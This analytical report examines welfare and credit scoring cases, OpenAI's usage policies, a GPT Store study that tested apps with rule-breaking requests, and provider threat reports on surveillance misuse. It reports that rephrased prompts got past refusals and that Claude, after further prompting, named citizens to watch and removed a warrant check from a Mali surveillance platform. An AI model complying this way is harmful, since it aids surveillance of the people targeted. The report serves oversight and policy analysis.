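Through freedom-of-information requests, the Dutch civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten found that SyRI had been used mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. In March 2018 the group, other organisations and two private individuals sued the state. The state refused to disclose the risk model even in court, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to it. The Hague District Court therefore could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system.

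In February 2020 the court ruled for the plaintiffs, who had never seen the formula. It found that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal.

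SyRI had achieved little by then. AlgorithmWatch reports that five municipalities asked for an analysis in its first five years and only two of the projects went ahead. The newspaper De Volkskrant found in 2019 that none had detected a new case of fraud.

Another Dutch scoring model was much less visible. Journalists working on Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found their lead in plans they had obtained for neighbourhood anti-fraud projects. The plans mentioned a "risk model" that the benefits authorities used to flag suspicious addresses. The journalists later confirmed that it was the same algorithm that had featured in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters.

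### Benefit claimants in France

CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, gives each claimant a suspicion score and uses it to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people. The score rises if a claimant has a low income, is unemployed, or receives the minimum income or disability benefits.

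In October 2024, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026. They are asking the court to ban the algorithm on data protection and discrimination grounds. The French ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion that the campaigners say confirmed the discrimination. The campaigners also obtained a 2025 internal CNAF study that they say acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

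The study covered two versions of the model. CNAF used one of them, the 2018 model, until January 2026, when it switched to a new one. It had previously refused to disclose the code of the algorithm it was using, but it published the new model's source code on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net, CNAF was still arguing in court that the current code had to stay secret. The campaigners then asked for the 2018 model, which CNAF used at the time of the decision they were challenging. CNAF had not replied when La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed its next observations.

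CNAF presents the new algorithm as more transparent and has set up an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations. It reports that in 2025 it carried out 29.2 million checks and detected more than €508.8 million in fraud, up from €449.2 million the year before. These totals do not show how much of the fraud the scores helped to find.

The French system might not fail the test in Article 5(1)(c). Income and benefit status are relevant to allocating benefits, so the Commission might accept that the data comes from a related context. The stronger argument against the system would be that treating people as more suspect because they are poor or disabled is unjustified. Campaigners can make that argument only because they know which factors raise the score.

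### SCHUFA and the right to ask

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments such as repaying a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. Lenders used its scores openly, so the existence of the scoring was already known. Case C-634/21 began when a loan applicant who had been refused after a poor score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

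According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. Before the judgment, a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Arnal (2025) writes in *Unfit for purpose* that the judgment put widely used scoring practices under greater legal scrutiny.

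A later judgment, C-203/22, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, held that a company must give people meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions, including the procedures and principles behind the score. Neither judgment banned credit scoring or concerned Article 5, but they gave a person who had been refused a way to ask about the decision without relying on a leak or a campaign group.

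### The same work done with a chatbot

Suppose a town has 200 applications for a hardship grant and enough money for 80. An official pastes the case notes into a chatbot, along with any of the applicants' social media posts she has found, and asks it to rank the applicants by how likely they are to be exaggerating their need. The 30 people ranked most likely to be exaggerating get a home visit, and some of them are later refused the grant.

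This probably meets every part of the test. The notes and posts cover months or years, they concern behaviour and personal circumstances, and a ranking counts as a score. A home visit on suspicion of fraud is unfavourable treatment. The posts come from a context that the Commission gives as an example of unrelated data. If the official had pasted in only the income and household details from the application forms, the ranking might well have been lawful.

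Critics of SyRI, CNAF and SCHUFA knew that the scoring existed and fought over how it worked. Here, nobody outside the office knows there is a ranking. The two situations leave different traces:

| Trace | Purpose-built scoring | The town's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to start scoring | A law and gazette notices for SyRI | Possibly none, since one official can start alone |
| Purchase or planning | Typically a tender or a project plan, like those Lighthouse Reports obtained | An invoice for chatbot accounts that does not mention benefits |
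| Data used | 17 categories listed in the SyRI decree | Whatever the official pasted in |
| Method | A fixed model, such as the code CNAF published | A prompt and a general-purpose model |
| Record of results | SyRI's register of risk reports, kept for up to two years | The chat log, if nobody has deleted it |
| Effect on people | An inspection or a refused loan | A home visit or a letter of refusal |

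The EU's public database of AI systems is unlikely to fill the gap. It is meant for systems sold for high-risk purposes, and for systems used in a high-risk area that their providers have decided are not high-risk. A chatbot sold for general office work need not appear there as a tool for assessing benefits. The town might itself count as the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act can treat an organisation as the provider if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. But an official who thinks of the chatbot as a writing aid will not register it. Some entries will also reveal less than originally planned. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by a network of digital rights groups, providers who declare their system not high-risk no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell it.

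A freedom-of-information request could fail for a similar reason. If a journalist asks which algorithms the town uses to assess claimants, the records department may truthfully answer "none". The journalist would do better to request invoices for AI subscriptions, then staff instructions and chats from the weeks when the office assessed the grants. Even purpose-built systems can be hard to trace this way. France has had a law on the transparency of public algorithms since 2016. Yet Odap, an observatory of public algorithms, found that information is lacking on the systems' budgets, their designers and sometimes their existence, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

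### What the chat log can prove

If the log survives, it is better evidence than anything the plaintiffs had against SyRI. It contains the official's plain-language question about who was exaggerating, the social media posts and the resulting ranking of names, so no expert has to interpret source code. But the official may have used a personal account or deleted the chat, and the provider would have no copy under zero data retention.

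CNAF's published code lets an outsider study how the model treats disabled claimants compared with other claimants. A chatbot's log does not contain a formula that can be studied this way. The chatbot may also rank the same 200 people differently if someone asks it twice, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

Nobody outside the Dutch government could run SyRI, but an investigator can buy access to the same chatbot. If she had the prompt and the files, she could repeat the request a hundred times, changing only an applicant's name or nationality, and see whether that person moves up the list of suspects. This would be good evidence of bias in the method, but it would not establish why a particular applicant came 12th in the original ranking.

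She would also have to show that the office acted on the ranking. The official may say that she read every file herself and used the chatbot only as a second opinion. If so, its output may not have played an important enough role. The list of home visits would help test that claim. If 28 of the 30 people visited were among the chatbot's top 30 suspects, the official's explanation would be hard to believe.

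Poor records could count against the town. If an authority investigates and the Commission's view prevails, the town has to show which data it used and why the treatment was justified. An office that kept no log and wrote no instructions would struggle to do that. The SyRI case was decided under a different law, but the state lost it partly because nobody could check what it had done.

### What an applicant can ask for

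A refused applicant could use the GDPR rights at issue in the credit cases. If the office drew strongly on the ranking, she can argue that the decision was automated, even though an official signed the letter. The office would then owe her meaningful information about the logic involved. It is less clear what that means for a chatbot. The office could give her the prompt, the information it pasted in about her and her place in the ranking. It could also ask the chatbot to explain the ranking, but the chatbot would write a new text that might not reflect how it produced the ranking.

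Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on certain high-risk systems. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines this right together with the GDPR. The high-risk list generally includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. But public authorities have a longer postponement of the high-risk duties, until August 2030 according to EDRi. It is uncertain how much Article 86 will help benefit applicants before then.

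All these rights are useful only if someone suspects that a chatbot was involved. Welfare advisers and social workers may suspect it sooner than the applicant, because they see many letters from the same office. The French coalition includes an association of social workers, several trade unions and groups representing claimants, who are well placed to notice a pattern. An obvious clue would be a letter that mentions a holiday the applicant never told the office about.

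## OpenAI's usage policies and the apps in its store

If the official who ranked the hardship applicants used ChatGPT, she also broke her office's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which bind every customer, forbid using its services to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits. This breach would be easier to prove than a breach of Article 5 of the AI Act, because OpenAI's rule has far fewer conditions.

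### The policy beside Article 5

The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, but its privacy bans are older. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* that the data company Databricks stored in November 2025 has the same wording on scoring and emotions. According to its changelog, OpenAI also updated the policy "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the EU bans began to apply.

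Much of the vocabulary comes from Article 5, but most of the conditions are missing:

| Use | What Article 5 bans | What OpenAI bans |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring over a period of time that leads to bad treatment, if the treatment is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context | Evaluating or classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
| Emotions at work or in education | Inferring them from biometric data, in the Commission's reading, without a medical or safety reason | Inferring them from any data, unless necessary for medical or safety reasons |
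| Crime prediction | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits | Nearly the same |
| Facial recognition databases | Building them by indiscriminate scraping | Any such database without the consent of the people in it |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Use for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | Any use |
| Manipulation | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Manipulating or deceiving people, with no stated threshold of harm |

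A call centre that switches from recordings to transcripts to stay outside Article 5 can still break OpenAI's policy on emotions. A team leader who asks ChatGPT which agents sound demotivated violates that policy whether she uploads audio or text.

The scoring ban is so wide that OpenAI can hardly mean it literally. It would stop an online shop from scoring customers on their return rates, which the Commission allows, and someone at home from rating friends for a quiz team. It is also hard to reconcile with another rule in the same policy, which forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit and essential government services "without human review". That rule implies that such uses are acceptable if a person checks them. But a recruiter who carefully reviews ChatGPT's ranking of job applicants has still used ChatGPT to evaluate people, probably by their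 personal traits. The policy gives no examples of allowed or banned evaluations, so a customer can't tell which ones would lead OpenAI to close its account.

The policy is more flexible than the Act in that OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to some of its restrictions, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it may waive. National security and law enforcement customers need its approval in any case. A police force with OpenAI's permission to identify faces in a crowd would still need to qualify for one of the Act's exceptions.

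### "Certain technical safeguards"

OpenAI's help page on the EU bans follows the statute more closely than its usage policies do. It paraphrases the eight original prohibitions and keeps the conditions that the policies omit, including the unrelated-context test for social scoring. The two pages therefore contain different bans on social scoring, and customers have to obey the wider one.

On the page, OpenAI asks customers to avoid anything illegal under the Act "if they are located or established in the EU". But the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used there. An American firm that scores job applicants for a Dutch client could therefore wrongly conclude from the page that Article 5 does not apply to it.

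OpenAI does not say what its "certain technical safeguards" are or which of the eight bans they cover. The Commission wants safeguards to be verifiable, but nobody outside the company can verify these from that description, though the AI Office could demand the details.

OpenAI described its enforcement more fully in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Automated classifiers flagged content that might violate the policies, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were working. A user who repeatedly sent prompts that broke the rules could get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. This approach suits requests that are objectionable in themselves, such as one for a phishing email. A request to rank 200 grant applicants looks like office work, so a classifier that flagged it would also flag many harmless requests.

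OpenAI used to ask developers what they were building. Its changelog shows that it had an "App Review" process by March 2022. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied instead on "a combination of automated and manual methods" to find violations. Registration depended on developers being honest, but it gave OpenAI a description of each product, and a tool for scoring tenants would have been hard to describe as harmless. With monitoring, OpenAI has to infer what a product does from its traffic.

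OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) brings back prior approval for national security bodies, law enforcement bodies, and intermediaries that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. The requirement does not apply to a company merely because its product runs on an OpenAI model. A small firm that sells call-analysis software to employers can therefore still start using one without telling OpenAI what the software does.

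### Other developers' rules

Most large developers have similar policies, though they ban different things. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. For each developer, Klyman looked for binding restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any document that these incorporated. Klyman went through the policies line by line, listed 127 prohibited uses, and recorded which developers banned each one.

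Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named only six. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only nine banned political content and seven banned surveillance. The count measures how detailed a policy is, not how strict it is. All 30 policies banned content that violates the law, and a developer can argue that this ban alone already excludes much of what Article 5 prohibits.

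Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. Klyman's blog post of the same title reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these bans and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. A year later, ten of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level details of enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

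Those surveys were early editions of an annual index. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Five of the questions concern usage policies: who may use the model, which uses the company bans, how it enforces the bans, whether it publishes enforcement statistics, and whether the rules differ by region.

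The companies averaged 69% on these five questions, against about 41% on the whole index, partly because every company got the two points for stating who may use its model and for what. OpenAI scored 60%, so it earned only one of the other three points and must have fallen short on its enforcement methods, its enforcement statistics or both. Meta scored 40%, so it earned no points for either. Anthropic got all five points.

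The index measures disclosure, so a company can get full marks for publishing statistics that show weak enforcement. Its scores are also hard to compare with those from earlier years. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that OpenAI's overall score fell by 14 points from 2024, but the researchers had made several questions stricter and dropped those about whether users get a justification and can appeal. OpenAI offers an appeal, according to its policy.

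### Testing the GPT Store

Outsiders can't see whom OpenAI warns or bans, but they can test the apps in its GPT Store. The store offers "custom GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT that a user has adapted by writing instructions, uploading files or connecting outside services. Building one takes no programming skills. OpenAI reviews each app before publication, using automated and manual checks.

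OpenAI could have found many of the reported violations with simple searches of its own store. Its rules used to ban GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", yet *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reported that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots tagged with that word. The news site TechCrunch also found many apps that seemed to break the store's rules, including some advertised as removing ChatGPT's safeguards, according to *A report exposes policy violations in OpenAI's GPT Store*.

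In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of spot check. They searched the store for keywords in three areas covered by OpenAI's rules: romantic companionship ("girlfriend", "relationship"), privacy and hacking ("hacker", "cybersecurity"), and academic dishonesty ("homework", "exam"). They found 821 apps, and 782 remained after they excluded 19 that had no description and 20 that failed for technical reasons.

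For each app, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that fitted the app's description and invited it to break the relevant rule. One example asked how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. The researchers' software sent the requests through the ordinary ChatGPT website. GPT-4o then judged each answer against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rule, which the researchers had written because the original was too vague to apply consistently. They counted an app as in breach if any of its answers broke the rule.

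By this standard, 459 of the 782 apps (58.7%) broke the rules. The rate was 98.0% for romantic apps, about two thirds for academic apps and 7.4% for cybersecurity apps. The overall figure depends heavily on this mix and is not an estimate for the whole store, because the researchers looked for apps where they expected violations.

### How far to trust the automated judge

To check the judge, a researcher labelled 40 requests and answers by hand. GPT-4o agreed on about 97.5% of them, or all but one. That is a small sample, and false alarms add up because a single bad answer is enough to flag an app. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 12% of apps that had given five acceptable answers. The true rate of false flags was probably lower, at least in cybersecurity, where the judge flagged only 7.4% of all apps. Mistakes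 on this scale can't explain a breach rate of 98%, or even two thirds.

The researchers had also planned to use indirect requests, such as asking how a character in a story might impersonate a bank. When three of them labelled a trial set, they mostly agreed on direct requests, but their agreement on indirect ones was barely better than chance, so they left indirect requests out of the main test. If three people with shared guidelines can't agree whether an answer breaks a rule, an automated filter has no reliable standard to learn from.

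A bigger concern is that the judge counted an app as academically dishonest if it wrote a complete essay on request, when dishonesty depends on what the user does with the essay. A student may hand it in as her own work, or a teacher may want a model answer to discuss in class. Rodriguez and colleagues got round this difficulty, which Article 5 also poses, by treating the output as the violation. That makes the test practical, but some of the "breaches" may be harmless.

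### The app or the model

The researchers sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT to see whether the apps had caused the breaches. They could do this for 688 of the 782 apps. The older GPT-4 model got the same verdict as the app in 93.0% of cases, and GPT-4o did in 92.7%. Of the 382 apps in this group that had broken the rules, 348 did so on requests that also led GPT-4 to break them, so about nine in ten of the breaches did not depend on anything the app's builder had added.

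The builder made a difference in fewer cases. GPT-4 behaved better than 34 of the apps and worse than 14. Some romantic apps took on a partner's persona or linked to other companies' chatbots, which ordinary ChatGPT did not do.

This makes removing apps a rather weak remedy. If OpenAI deletes a homework app that writes whole essays, the student can ask ChatGPT for one directly. Changing the model would affect every app at once, but also everyone with a legitimate reason to make the same request.

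One cybersecurity app's response to requests for help building a monitoring tool depended on a few words. It gave technical guidance when the request mentioned network administration, refused when the request said that the users had not consented, and helped again when the request didn't mention consent.

Rodriguez and colleagues did not test any use banned by Article 5. Their results are also dated, because OpenAI has since replaced the models they used and dropped the ban on romantic companions from its usage policies. But an authority could use the same method, searching for apps that promise to screen tenants or measure staff morale and sending each one invented data. Cost would not be the obstacle, since the researchers spent only $10.06 on the AI models for all 782 apps. As with a test purchase, the authority would still have to find out who was using the app and for what.

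### Reporting violations to OpenAI

The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company thanked them and pointed them to a public form for reporting apps one at a time, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many apps. Two weeks after that, seven of the apps had disappeared from the store, including one that offered sexual guidance to teenagers and others for academic cheating and hacking.

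Seven is a poor result against 459 apps in breach. Two weeks is a short time, and OpenAI may have disagreed with many of the verdicts or been dealing with the underlying model instead. But it had already been given a list of suspect apps, and finding them is usually the hard part.

OpenAI also seems to do little to check the privacy policies it requires. An app can use "Actions" to exchange data with another company's servers, for example to send applicants' scores to a personnel system. OpenAI requires such apps to link to a privacy policy, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) notes that it does not review what the policy says. One app's link was a placeholder address that led nowhere. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found accessible privacy policies for only 73 of 170 medical apps with Actions. A larger survey, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024),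 covered 119,274 apps and found several Actions that collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits.

The missing privacy policies matter here because an Action sends data to another company. OpenAI may see the applicants' scores leave, but only that company and its customers can see what it does with them. The privacy policy is one of the few documents where an outsider might find out.

### The ban on political campaigning

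OpenAI's rules on political campaigning have a longer public record than its rules on scoring. In 2023 the company banned using its models to produce campaign material aimed at particular groups of voters. That August, at The Washington Post's request, ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and another urging city dwellers in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden.

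In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. A political group supporting Phillips had commissioned the bot. OpenAI acted after The Washington Post wrote about it, and Delphi then took it offline. The policy gave OpenAI a clear reason to cut off Delphi, but it was a newspaper that drew attention to the bot, even though the bot was public and bore the candidate's name.

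The rules are now much more specific. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to write campaign emails or texts, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to particular groups are still banned even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. The rules apply to everyone, including people with no official role in a campaign.

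These details make the ban easier to enforce because OpenAI can observe many of the things they describe. It can identify an account that produces 40,000 variations of one appeal, or that connects ChatGPT to a bulk texting service, without guessing the customer's motives. A single message is harder to judge, and it is unclear whether the Post's two requests would violate the 2026 rules, since the reporters wanted one message for each group and had no plans to send them to voters.

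OpenAI has published nothing comparable for scoring or emotion inference. Its help page restates Article 5 without giving examples of what a customer may do, although its campaigning page includes such examples. OpenAI could publish a similar page for employers, explaining that ChatGPT may summarise a customer complaint but may not assess an agent's mood from the call or its transcript.

### What an unenforced rule is worth

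The strongest practical argument for usage policies is that they let a provider act quickly. OpenAI can close an account without proving a breach of Article 5, because its policy lets it withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. It has closed accounts on similar grounds over suspected surveillance.

Policies may also prevent some misuse without any enforcement. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody checks. This is plausible for a company whose lawyers read the terms before it signs, but much less so for a team leader who just opens ChatGPT. Klyman doubts that these policies fundamentally change how the average individual behaves.

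By contrast, Klyman describes usage policies as a way for developers to shift responsibility and liability to users. A company can publish a ban for almost nothing if it does not invest in enforcing it. When misuse comes to light, the company can say that the customer broke the ban. Chinese rules require providers to act against illegal use by issuing warnings or suspending the service. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it does not require them to enforce those policies.

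The charge is fair, but the tactic would work better against customers than against a regulator, because the Commission also expects safeguards against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's policy could even be used against it, since a company that has prohibited inferring emotions in the workplace can't easily claim it never foresaw anyone trying it.

The policy gives employees and benefit applicants no contractual rights, but they can report violations. If an agent at the call centre learns that her manager is using ChatGPT to look for demotivated staff, OpenAI could in principle check the account's stored conversations and close the account within days. The experience of Rodriguez and colleagues is not encouraging, though a report about one named employer is easier to handle than a list of several hundred apps. Closing the account would also stop the call centre's lawful uses, and the call centre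 could then move to another provider.

The drawback of stricter enforcement is that OpenAI would have to examine more of its customers' conversations. The ban on social scoring is so broad that OpenAI would also find technical violations in almost every personnel department that uses ChatGPT. It has to choose which violations to pursue, and neither the policy nor the help page explains how. If OpenAI published a yearly count of the accounts it has closed for social scoring or for inferring workers' emotions, the public could see whether it pursues any.

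## How OpenAI and Anthropic look for banned surveillance and profiling

OpenAI and Anthropic are more open about surveillance than about social scoring or emotion inference. Both publish threat reports describing groups of accounts they have closed and what the users were doing. Most of the surveillance cases involve people working for security agencies in China or Iran. The AI Act will rarely reach these users, but they broke the companies' own rules against monitoring and profiling people. The reports show how a provider finds a banned use among millions of ordinary conversations, and how little it may learn about what happened afterwards.

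### The accounts OpenAI closed in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool, which would read posts on X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms, pick out calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. One user had ChatGPT debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. The group also asked ChatGPT to translate English-language screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights. In *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, Metz (2025) quotes an OpenAI investigator as saying the company had not uncovered such a tool before.

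The users worked mainland Chinese office hours and wrote their prompts in Chinese. Their editing requests were the most revealing evidence. They had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. One user also asked for help with what looked like an end-of-year performance review.

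OpenAI could not verify these claims. It saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, since the code most often referred to a version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. It also did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes several users. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would look for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. This user may have connected through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Another, probably linked to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to check transport bookings against police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were travelling. Others asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in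 Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question.

OpenAI banned these users too. It could not confirm whether any Chinese agency had used the probe or the travel-warning system, or what technology the travel-warning system was supposed to run on. It also cautioned that the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than large institutions adopting it.

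In most of these cases, users asked ChatGPT to write documents about surveillance, such as proposals and sales pitches, rather than to conduct it. These are ordinary office documents, objectionable only because of the product they described. A more careful user could have left out the customer and the purpose and still gotten usable text.

### OpenAI's reports of 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". These were campaigns to pressure and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province alone. They also described using AI for monitoring and profiling, mainly with open-weight models the teams ran on their own machines.

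OpenAI could check more than usual in this case because the user described things that had left traces online. Its investigators found a hashtag, a website and a fake obituary of a dissident that matched the reports. They could not confirm that the teams had used the models named in the reports. OpenAI banned the account.

The same user had earlier asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model despite the refusal. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back.

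OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a smaller case. A group of users who requested political cartoons and social media comments also asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them, analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The users connected through VPNs and used terms typical of China's police system, for example in requests about petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI banned them as well, although it could not establish which institution they worked for.

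### Anthropic's report of September 2026

In the cases that Anthropic disclosed, its model Claude did much more of the surveillance work itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. They include these:

| Suspected users | Work they gave Claude | Clues to who they were |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial surveillance vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning | The platform resembled one in a leaked company brochure |
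| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Writing files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, including leverage to use against them | Internal templates, and a user who admitted to being a state information security officer |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Daily briefings on dissidents, and a list of private citizens to "control" | Government report formats and an in-house manual on using AI |
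| A contractor, probably for Chinese state security | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and coaching attempts to recruit informants | Prompts in Chinese and the choice of targets |
| Two Iranian security units | Building surveillance software and analysing 155,216 tweets | Both fed the same case-management system |

Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. It was less sure who the users were and what they had done with the results. It had low confidence that the recruiter in Syria was a contractor rather than a state agency. It caught the commercial vendor at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages, which might have included hacking people's devices, had been used against real targets.

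Anthropic also admits that its safeguards performed unevenly. Claude refused to write one weekly report for the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to intercept, question or watch closely. The guidance comes close to what Article 5 calls social scoring, because it sorts people by their behaviour and leads to harsh treatment. In another of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. With the Iranian units, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often agreed to write software that would do so, such as a browser extension that collects user names, which looks much like other programming work.

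### What the bans achieved

The largest system in Anthropic's report kept running after Anthropic banned the account used to build it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Closing the account stopped the consultant from getting more engineering help from Claude, but the platform was already running in Mali on other models that the intelligence service hosts itself.

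Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company has seen users move to open-source models once its safeguards or bans become too much trouble. A ban is therefore most useful early, as with the commercial vendor, or when the user depends on the model every day. The Chinese religious affairs desk depended on Claude to do the work of a whole team of analysts, so it at least had to find a replacement.

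### Would an employer be as easy to catch?

Many of the users in these reports made their surveillance work easier to detect by writing in the vocabulary of a security agency, pasting in official templates or naming the government client. Those in China were also breaking a simpler rule, because OpenAI does not offer its models there. Anthropic banned the Iranian accounts partly for using Claude from an unsupported country. A provider that suspects surveillance but can't prove it may therefore be able to close the account because of the user's location.

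None of this would expose the call-centre team leader or the town official who asks a chatbot which grant applicants are exaggerating. Both look like ordinary users. The official, for example, writes from a supported country during office hours, on an account her employer pays for, and has no reason to mention state security.

The published cases also weren't a random sample, since Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. They show that its investigators can find a police unit that writes its own AI manual, but not how many less conspicuous users the investigators missed.

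### From a suspicious prompt to a closed account

Suppose a contractor uploads 25 social media posts and asks Claude to estimate each writer's location and political leaning, which is roughly what the commercial vendor did. The first check is by automated classifiers, programs that estimate whether the prompt or the answer breaks a rule. They can block the exchange or flag it for later review. Claude may also refuse the request. But the 25 posts could be part of a student project, so a classifier designed to avoid false alarms might let the request through.

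The next stage is to review activity across conversations. If the same account sends hundreds of similar batches, a summary of its activity will look much less like a student project than any single request does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar focus on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation, because each account may look harmless alone. Anthropic found a second group of accounts behind one Chinese monitoring operation because the two groups shared technical infrastructure. In another case, two of three linked operations had used the same commercial VPN connection. Such links can mislead, however, since many unrelated customers may use the same VPN.

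Human reviewers read conversations only after something has raised suspicion. The first lead can come from the company's own filters or, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, from its enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

The company then decides on a sanction. A user who breaks a rule once may get only a warning, and Anthropic has said it generally does not remove accounts for a single violation of its ban on sexually explicit content. But every surveillance case described above ended in a ban. Afterward, the company may share its findings with other companies or the authorities and use them to improve its classifiers.

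The total number of bans is much larger than the threat reports suggest. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those it had enough detail to assess. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and publicly reported since February 2024. Neither figure covers surveillance alone.

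### Clio

Clio is Anthropic's best-documented tool for looking across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. The tool first extracts basic facts from each conversation, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted. A model writes a short summary of what the user wanted and is told to leave out private details.

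Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and a description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something as specific as dark comedy.

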